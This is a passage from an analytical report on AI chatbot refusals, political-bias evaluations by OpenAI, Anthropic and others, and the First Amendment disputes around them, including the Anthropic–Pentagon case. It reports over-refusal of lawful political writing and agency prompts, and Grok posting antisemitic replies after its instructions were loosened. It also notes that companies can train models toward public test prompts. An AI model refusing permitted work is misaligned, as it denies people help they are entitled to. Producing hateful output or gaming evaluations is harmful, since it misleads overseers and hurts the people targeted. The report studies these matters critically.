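The formula also uses a single V for everyone. If only one party's supporters can threaten a company's contracts, V rises only for their requests, and a company that follows the formula will start to favour them. Pressure can also raise H. When Missouri's attorney general threatened four companies over a ranking of presidents, he made it riskier for them to answer requests for such a ranking.

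### OpenAI's policy of intellectual freedom

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision in February 2025, about three weeks after Trump's inauguration, and committed the company to "intellectual freedom". Under this policy, no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. The model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but OpenAI encourages it to answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda.

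On paper, this still allows refusals based on harm but no longer allows refusing an idea merely because it is controversial. But OpenAI's stated goals also include maintaining its "license to operate", which presumably means staying acceptable to the public and officials. Like H and V, that goal concerns costs to the company, and it could justify refusals to avoid scandal as well as refusals to avoid injury.

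A year later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained the policy in more detail. Hard rules are limits that neither users nor developers can override. Most of them forbid the model to contribute to catastrophes or physical harm, break laws, or undermine the order of priority among its instructions. OpenAI says it adds rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. The ban on breaking laws could still bring back political refusals where the law restricts speech.

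Everything else is a default that users or developers can change. Objectivity is one of these defaults, so a user can explicitly ask for a one-sided essay. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A slant picked up in training wouldn't break that promise, though it would fall short of the default.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it. A reply that first asks the user to consider the ethics of selling tobacco violates the policy, even though it contains no open refusal. The policy is stricter than many outside tests, which count only open refusals.

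The Model Spec describes a target that OpenAI says is usually zero to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior. OpenAI also admits that training can teach a model things that contradict the policy.

### OpenAI's test for political bias

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which describes a test of how well its models kept to this standard. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged liberal version, the user asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization". In the charged conservative version, the user calls immigration an invasion and asks why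 the military isn't stopping it.

GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, then graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying that view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one legitimate side more fully than another
- refusing a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec.

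Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138. OpenAI found about 30% less bias in GPT-5. Unjustified refusals were rare in all the models. The models were least neutral when answering strongly worded liberal questions. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. It acknowledges that this figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics.

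The finding about refusals may be compatible with The Future of Free Speech's 2025 test, even though GPT-5 often declined to write Facebook posts in that test. All of OpenAI's published sample prompts are questions, and a chatbot can answer every question about immigration and still decline to write a post about it. OpenAI's definition also excludes any refusal that its own policy justifies, so the company could lower its count by changing the policy.

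Another weakness is that the grader was one of the models being tested. According to *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study of seven chatbots by the Washington think tank Brookings, OpenAI also provided no way to reproduce the test and little detail about how it developed the prompts.

For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), The Washington Post asked the models behind several chatbots political questions written by researchers. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly all of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Google's Gemini offered both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

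One-sided coverage is on OpenAI's own list of biases, so the company can't dismiss the result as irrelevant. It could reply that an accurate answer sometimes supports one side. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that some studies have found that factual models can appear biased because the facts favour one party's position. That might explain some of the answers, but it is hard to believe that it explains nearly all of them when Gemini reported points on both sides.

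### Anthropic's even-handedness test

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair approaching one topic from two opposing political positions. The pairs covered 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and factual analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on whether the model helped both sides with similar depth and quality, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

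| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The models rarely refused requests. Grok 4 refused almost none, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, Claude Opus 4.1 5%, and Llama 4 the most, at 9%.

The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-5. Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that tells them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It says such prompts can make a substantial difference. Gemini still came first, so a model can score well without one, but GPT-5 might have scored closer to Claude with OpenAI's instructions.

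A Claude model also graded the Claude models. To check for favouritism, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same responses. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The two AI graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for answers that seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's poor score therefore depends partly on how a grader treats evasive answers. Differences in how to treat such answers also caused most of the disagreement between SpeechMap's judges.

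Anthropic tries to make Claude even-handed in two ways. In the system prompt, it tells Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in terms that side would accept. In training, it rewards responses that match written character traits. Fortune (2025) reports that the company has trained Claude not to imply that one ideology is superior.

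One of these traits, in use since early 2024, is that Claude does not write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. This may explain some of Claude Sonnet 4's refusals to write Facebook posts for The Future of Free Speech, since a post meant for publication looks more like campaign material than an essay does. The trait applies to every party, so it restricts a kind of task rather than a viewpoint, but it still prevents users from getting help with lawful political speech.

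Anthropic has repeated the test on newer models. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% in April and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. The company also sent these models 300 harmful election requests, such as for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as for campaign material. Opus responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 99.8% of the time. This suggests that Anthropic no longer wants its models to avoid ordinary campaign writing, or at least that they no longer do.

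By September, Mythos 5.1 had scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic traced the improvement to requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests for attempts to persuade the user. In October, it gave three more models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a score of 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The machine-run news site also tested two of these models on 36 prompt pairs of its own, with a judge from outside Anthropic, and found them even-handed on 34 to 36. The result is encouraging, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish a model that is even-handed 94% of the time from one that is even-handed 99% of the time.

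Brookings criticises both companies' tests for a lack of transparency. The criticism applies more to OpenAI's test than to Anthropic's, because Anthropic published its prompts and its instructions to the grader. But once prompts are public, a company can train a model towards them, deliberately or not, so a score near 100% on a year-old public test is weaker evidence than the same score on new questions.

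A model can also score highly on even-handedness and still refuse many requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% on Anthropic's test but completed less than a third of SpeechMap's requests, some of which are more extreme than Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 50.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 20.8%.

### Meta's changes to Llama

Meta was more open about the political direction of its changes. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated subjects, as 404 Media reported. The company said it wanted Llama to understand and articulate both sides. interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, lists the results that Meta published:

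- Llama 4 refused about 2% of requests on debated topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.
- It refused opposing requests unequally less than 1% of the time.
- It showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate similar to Grok's.

Outside tests found higher refusal rates, 9% in Anthropic's test and 5% in The Future of Free Speech's, though each used its own prompts. Llama 4 Scout refused users with conservative biographies more often, but this may not contradict Meta's low figure for unequal refusals, because Meta may have compared opposing requests rather than different users.

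Critics saw the change as a political gesture. The Axios article *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) quotes Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who calls it a "blatant ideological play" for the Trump administration's favour. The circumstances partly support her. Earlier in 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had apologised for "too much censorship" when he announced looser moderation of the company's social networks. But Meta could be right that its older model refused too much, even if it was also courting the administration.

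Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that fewer refusals were worth advertising. He told Axios that refusals are important for making a model that many people can use. His point holds for harmful requests, but Meta's figures covered debated political and social topics, where a refusal is harder to justify.

GLAAD, an LGBTQ+ rights organisation, noticed Llama 4 referring to discredited conversion therapy practices, which claim to change a person's sexual orientation. It said that this kind of balance "legitimizes harmful falsehoods". Major medical organisations have condemned the practice, so an answer that gives its supporters equal standing misleads the user. A company can avoid this by separating questions of value, where both sides deserve a hearing, from questions of fact, though this is harder when a topic involves both, as conversion therapy does.

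### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI's chatbot provides the best-known example of what loosening can cost. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler in public replies on X. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

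xAI gave a different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that a code update late on July 7 had accidentally brought back old instructions and changed how Grok handled users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. A report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes one of the old instructions, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI said the update had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

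The timing fits xAI's account, because the posts came within a day of the update. But the account doesn't excuse the company. The instruction xAI said it had restored by accident closely resembled one it had deliberately published a few days earlier, so it plainly wanted Grok to be less careful about giving offence. The language model mattered too, because neither instruction told Grok to praise Hitler, and a model with firmer training could have been blunt without doing so.

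Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", in effect that it had refused too little. The company deleted posts and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), took steps to block hate speech before Grok could post it. It also removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

Grok's replies on X are public, unlike most chatbot conversations. A bad answer there can quickly reach a large audience and embarrass the company, so H is higher than for the same answer in a private chat. A company could reasonably set a stricter limit for a bot that publishes its replies than for one that drafts text for a user, who then decides whether to publish it.

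### xAI's edit to Grok 4 Fast

xAI later loosened another model after an outside test found it too restrictive. SpeechMap gave Grok 4 Fast a score of about 78%, when xAI's models usually score above 90%. Someone from the company then asked for a retest, because xAI had edited the model's system prompt to reduce refusals. The score rose from 77.5% to 94.1% in reasoning mode and from 77.9% to 97.9% with reasoning off. In other words, the share of requests that the model failed to complete fell by about three-quarters in one mode and nine-tenths in the other.

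This change has the clearest cause of any described here. xAI edited the instructions with the stated purpose of reducing refusals, contacted the project that had criticised it, and got the reduction it wanted. The edit is enough to explain the result, without better training or an order from the US government. SpeechMap regards the episode as its first major success.

The speed of the change should also worry people who want refusals to be reliable. If a company can remove most of a model's refusals of contentious requests by editing a text file, it can restore them the same way, and most users would never know why. A higher SpeechMap score also doesn't indicate whether the new instructions weakened any refusals that prevented harm. Later models didn't fully keep the improvement, since Grok 4.20 scored low with reasoning off.

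### Politics and the other explanations

Republican complaints probably influenced some of these changes. Axios reported in November 2025 that technology companies had been adjusting their policies to satisfy such complaints even before Trump signed his July 2025 order on "woke AI". OpenAI's policy of intellectual freedom and Meta's release of Llama 4 both came after he took office but before the order, so the order can't have caused them, although the companies could have expected something like it.

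The order may have influenced companies' bias tests more than their policies. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) points out that companies still didn't know how to comply with the order when OpenAI released its test results in October. Anthropic published its test a month later, before the budget office issued its guidance. A vendor that already has a bias test can offer the results to federal buyers, and it would have an advantage if its test became the industry standard.

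Anthropic says it has trained Claude on traits related to political even-handedness since early 2024, when Biden was president, and it began reporting political bias assessments in February 2025. The Trump administration's demands therefore can't explain why this work began, though they could explain why the company later expanded and publicised it.

Better training is a serious alternative explanation. OpenAI measured how well its models followed the Model Spec in February 2025 and found a large improvement over its best system of May 2024. It attributed most of the improvement to "enhanced alignment", meaning that the models followed the policy better, and only some of it to changes in the policy itself. OpenAI has an interest in describing the change as technical progress, and the measurement covered all kinds of behavior, not just refusals. But its explanation is consistent with the fact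 that a model that judges risk better can answer more requests without becoming less safe.

Better training should reduce needless refusals on every subject, while political pressure should reduce them mainly on the subjects that politicians complain about. Anthropic's 2026 results fit the training explanation somewhat better, because Fable 5.1 refused almost no harmless questions about suicide, eating disorders or child safety, none of which figures much in the argument over "woke AI". However, these results don't show when refusal rates fell, and a company can improve its training because refusals draw damaging criticism. Refusal rates in outside tests also fell for several companies at once between 2024 and 2025, which either cause could explain.

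Competition and complaints from ordinary users also push AI companies to change their models. Meta and xAI have presented their models as willing to answer questions that others refuse. In 2026, according to Fox News, Musk promoted Grok 4.20 as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land. Grok answered "No", ChatGPT and Claude answered yes, and Gemini called the matter complex. Since ChatGPT and Claude had not refused or equivocated either, Musk was promoting an opinion he liked. OpenAI lists public feedback among the regular causes of changes to its policy.

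To look for political influence in chatbots' opinions, Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, one with 62 questions and one with 16. They asked each question three times in new conversations and compared the answers with earlier results. The mainstream chatbots still leaned left and did not move meaningfully to the right after the change of power in Washington. Grok was the exception, but it moved right on only one quiz, and the other placed it among "establishment liberals".

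This is good evidence against the idea that most companies had made their chatbots conservative to please the administration. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because a quiz forces the model to choose an opinion, whereas the new policies mostly concern balance and willingness to help. For example, OpenAI could have taught ChatGPT to write equally well for both parties without changing its quiz answers.

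Brookings did notice one change in refusals, but it was an increase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined quiz questions far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 had, even after several reminders to choose an answer. The researchers suspect that Anthropic had added safeguards, which would fit the company's stated aim of keeping Claude's political opinions out of its answers. A push for neutrality can therefore make a model refuse more often when users ask for its opinion, even as it refuses fewer requests for help expressing one.

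A later test suggests that the split between Grok and the others has widened. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI said the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Its policy also lets users override the default of objectivity with an explicit instruction, and telling the model not to hedge arguably counts as one. But that doesn't explain why GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always picked the Democrat, including in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

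## When government pressure over refusals becomes censorship

An American official can ask an AI company to change what its chatbot refuses, and the company can agree, without anyone breaking the law. The First Amendment matters when officials use the government's power to force the change. Courts have only begun to work out how it applies to AI, starting with whether a chatbot's output is speech.

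### Whose speech a chatbot's output is

A model's output could be the company's speech. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* compares the engineers who build a model, and the users who prompt it, to writers, directors and journalists. A company chooses the training data and writes the system prompt, so it shapes the text somewhat as an editor shapes a magazine. However, nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does.

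The output could also be the user's speech. Someone who asks for a protest flyer and hands it out is speaking, whatever tool wrote it. American law also protects the right to receive information, which would cover a user who only reads the answer.

The output could also be nobody's speech, because a model has no rights and no person chose the words. FIRE warns that if courts took this view, nothing would stop officials from mandating outputs. That slightly overstates the risk, since the user who hands out the flyer would still have rights, but the company would lose its main defence.

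Two rulings from May 2025 addressed the question but did not settle it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a teenager's suicide, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that they were speech at that stage, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule.

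In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT generated a false accusation that he had embezzled money. A Georgia state judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the accusation as fact. She applied ordinary defamation rules, some of which come from the First Amendment, but did not need to decide whose speech the accusation was. Neither ruling binds other courts, and the Supreme Court has not taken up the question.

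### Whether refusing is an editorial choice

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back without striking down either law because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content rules. A state can't override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of opinion.

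A company's rule that its chatbot won't write political advertising looks much like such a content rule. Unlike a feed, which contains other people's posts, a chatbot composes new text, which arguably helps the company. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with a message she rejected. A company ordered to make its chatbot write speeches could raise the same objection. The state could answer that nobody takes a chatbot's flyer for the company's own opinion, since the next user can ask for the opposite flyer.

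The company's claim is weaker when no person decided on the refusal. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool determines what counts as hateful. In *Garcia*, Conway cited Barrett's opinion.

A company's constitutional argument for keeping a refusal depends largely on the refusal being a human decision, as a written usage policy plainly is. Claude Sonnet 4's frequent refusals to criticise Taiwanese targets may not be human decisions, because nobody has shown that Anthropic wanted them. A company that calls a refusal an accident therefore gives up much of its constitutional argument.

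### When persuasion becomes a threat

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) is the Supreme Court's main recent decision on jawboning. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing it.

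To decide whether government pressure has become censorship, courts ask whether a reasonable person would understand the official to be threatening government action against the company. They consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

Andrew Bailey's letter to OpenAI about ChatGPT's ranking of presidents does badly on this test, because as Missouri's attorney general he had the power to carry out the investigation he threatened. He never sued, but that alone doesn't make the letter lawful, since Vullo's alleged threat would have been unlawful even if she never carried it out.

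Proving that pressure worked is harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Court dismissed claims that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts. The plaintiffs could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions they complained about. A user who suspects that an official is behind a chatbot's refusal would face the same difficulty, and it would be worse because companies disclose so little about training.

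### The government as a customer

A government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. It can specify what it wants and turn down a supplier that won't provide it. For example, an agency that needs speeches defending tariffs doesn't have to buy a chatbot that refuses to write them.

But the government can violate the First Amendment as a customer too. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a Kansas county could not end a trash hauler's contract in retaliation for his criticism of the county, unless its interests as a customer outweighed his right to speak. In a 2013 case about grants for fighting HIV, the Court held that the government could not require recipients to adopt its position on prostitution. These cases suggest that an agency may set terms for the model it uses but may not use the contract to control what the company says elsewhere.

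### The limits Anthropic would not drop

The most important test of these rules in 2026 was a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The fullest account of the facts is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for Claude Gov permitted foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered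 the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts. GSA's March draft clause would have given civilian agencies a similar licence.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

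These limits were contract terms, which are different from a chatbot's refusals. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used its model. If an officer had asked Claude Gov to help track American protesters, the terms would not have blocked the answer. The Pentagon would have breached the contract, and Anthropic might never have found out. The model might still have refused because of its training, but removing a sentence from the contract would not have changed that.

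An actual refusal did come up in the case. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The government later cited the episode as a reason for distrust, but it looks like over-refusal by a model set up for the general public.

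The difference affects the constitutional argument. A company that makes its chatbot decline to write a speech can at least claim to be making an editorial choice. A ban on using a product in weapons mainly restricts what the customer does, and the government argued that "no speech or expressive conduct" was involved. Lin found that Anthropic's statements about its limits and the reasons for them were protected speech. She did not rule on whether Claude's outputs are speech, the question left open in *Garcia*.

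### The supply-chain-risk designation

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it as a supplier, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Two days later, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

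On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even for non-military work. He signed formal designations under two laws in early March.

The government's first objection concerns who should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. Officials said they had lost trust in the company because it had refused lawful uses, one of its executives had questioned Claude's role in an operation, and it had suggested they call it in real time to request exceptions. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) also quotes government lawyers describing AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque".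 A distrusted supplier could therefore hide a change in its next version. On this view, the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence.

The concern about hidden behavior is reasonable, because researchers who test models often can't explain why a model refuses a request, and a military user might discover a trained refusal only during an operation. But the same concern applies to every company's models, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" systems. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

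Lin found stronger evidence of retaliation than of a security threat. In the Pentagon's only risk analysis, a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

The government replied that it would not have kept negotiating if it had objected to Anthropic's speech. The email alone is weak evidence of motive, but it undercuts the claim that officials feared sabotage. The memo and the social media posts connect the punishment to what Anthropic had said.

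### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Both cover the risk of sabotage or tampering, but the older law refers to an "adversary" and the 2018 law to "any person".

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
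| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
| Effect | Struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | Left the designation in place |

Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights and denied it a fair chance to respond before punishing it. She found that the looser standard for government customers did not apply, because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract. They had excluded Anthropic from agencies with no role in national security and tried to cut it off from private customers. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that standard. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

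The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it had refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case, citing the risk of judges managing the supply of AI during an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reported that in September the majority found it reasonable to designate a company that had refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

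Katsas's worry applies more to a trained refusal than to the disputed contract terms, which could not make Claude shut down. The Pentagon could reply that a company willing to insist on limits in a contract might also train them into its next model. In the San Francisco case, however, the government said its concern about hidden changes did not depend on its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

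The different laws may explain why the courts disagreed about the designations, but not why they disagreed about retaliation, since both considered largely the same events. Lin's conclusion on retaliation is more persuasive, because officials gave Anthropic's public criticism as one of their reasons and announced the punishment before completing the formal risk assessment. However, the appeals court was reviewing a narrower measure than the government-wide ban and the ban on private business.

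On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring any evidence of hostility. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

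In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling prevents the wider bans.

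If Lin is right, the government tried to suppress Amodei's criticism of its plans, not anything Claude wrote or declined to write. The demand for "all lawful uses" was not censorship in itself, because the Pentagon could have made the same demand, failed to get agreement and bought another company's model.

### The same rule for more refusals and for fewer

Under the test in *Vullo*, the same conduct by an official should get the same verdict whether the official wants a chatbot to refuse more requests or fewer.

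| Conduct | To get more refusals | To get fewer refusals | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | A senator calls a chatbot's answers about vaccines reckless | A senator calls its refusal to write a rally flyer cowardly | Lawful |
| Threat of investigation | A regulator demands that it stop criticising the president | A regulator demands that it write essays for the president's party | Unconstitutional |
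| Choice of supplier | An agency picks a model that refuses campaign work | An agency picks a model without that limit | Lawful |
| Punishment beyond the contract | Officials bar a company from all federal work for defending its permissive chatbot | Officials bar a company from all federal work for defending its limits | Unconstitutional under Lin's reasoning |

FIRE points out that Bailey represented Missouri in *Murthy*, where he argued that federal officials had violated the First Amendment by nudging platforms to police speech. His own letter to OpenAI went further than a nudge, so it would violate the First Amendment under the standard he urged on the Court. Anyone who calls Hegseth's ultimatum coercion but excuses similar threats to social media companies is also inconsistent. Hegseth's conduct is easier to identify as coercion than most government pressure because he set a deadline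 and named the penalty.

FIRE opposed both officials. It criticised Bailey's letter, and its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute joined, supported Anthropic against the Pentagon. The White House's anti-coercion proposal to Congress also covers pressure in both directions.

Some demands are more acceptable than others, even under equal treatment. The government may outlaw some material, such as sexual images of real children. An official who insists that a chatbot refuse to make such images is enforcing a valid law, but no valid law requires anyone to produce them.

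The symmetry also depends partly on whose speech the output is. If it is the company's, a government interferes with the company's expression whether it requires refusals or forbids them. If only users have rights in it, requiring refusals takes information away from them, while forbidding refusals gives them more. A court that recognised only users' rights, as Conway provisionally did in *Garcia*, might therefore find it easier to let governments forbid refusals than require them. That would suit today's critics of chatbot censorship, but it would also help a government that wanted a chatbot to write its propaganda.

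### FIRE's disclosure proposal and poll

FIRE's proposed remedy is the Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency Act, or SMART Act. It would make federal officials disclose their communications about content moderation with interactive computer services, which FIRE takes to include chatbots. FIRE also wants similar state laws, which would be needed to cover a case like Bailey's.

Disclosure would help with the problem in *Murthy*, because a user could compare the date of an official's message with the date a chatbot began refusing a subject. It would apply to requests for more refusals and to requests for fewer. An official could still warn a company that its chatbot was giving out instructions for making weapons, as long as the official disclosed the warning.

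The proposal would do less about companies that change their models to please an administration that has not contacted them. It would also have added little in Anthropic's case, where Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media.

FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 Americans, which the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth conducted for it from January 20 to 27, 2026. The margin of error was three percentage points. FIRE's announcement describes the questions without quoting them in full:

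| Question, as FIRE describes it | At least "somewhat" | "Very" or "extremely" |
|---|---|---|
| How important it is for governments to protect free speech when regulating AI | 92% | 60% |
| Concern that laws restricting AI-generated content could be used to suppress criticism of elected officials | 72% | 41% |
| Concern about the government regulating human-made expression that uses AI | 72% | 35% |
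| Concern about the everyday use of AI | 72% | 41% |

The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks, because few Americans would tell a pollster that free speech is unimportant, and the question did not ask them to give up anything for it. The 41% who were very or extremely concerned about the suppression of criticism are better evidence of worry. But the same share were as concerned about everyday uses of AI, so the poll does not show that the public opposes regulation. The published results also do not cover what Americans think about chatbots refusing requests, or about officials who try to stop those refusals.

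## Criteria for telling a justified restriction from ideological gatekeeping

First Amendment law limits what officials may do to an AI company, but most refusals involve no official, and American law lets the company refuse nearly anything. Judging whether a refusal was right requires a different standard. International human-rights law has one for governments that limit speech, and much of it also works for companies.

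### The human-rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A government may limit that freedom only if it meets three conditions:

- A law must state the limit clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
- The limit must serve a legitimate aim. The treaty accepts the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals.
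- The limit must be necessary and proportionate. The government has to choose the least restrictive measure that works, and the benefit has to justify the loss of speech.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, adds in General Comment No. 34 that a government must identify the precise threat and show that the speech is directly connected to it. The Oversight Board notes that the committee also gives political expression especially strong protection. The committee considers laws that penalise criticism of the authorities incompatible with the treaty.

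The treaty binds governments. For companies, the Board relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. Principle 19 makes a company responsible for addressing harm it is directly linked to through a business relationship, so an AI developer should care about what its model refuses inside other companies' products. Under Principle 23, a company that faces conflicting demands, such as a repressive local law, should look for ways to honour human rights anyway.

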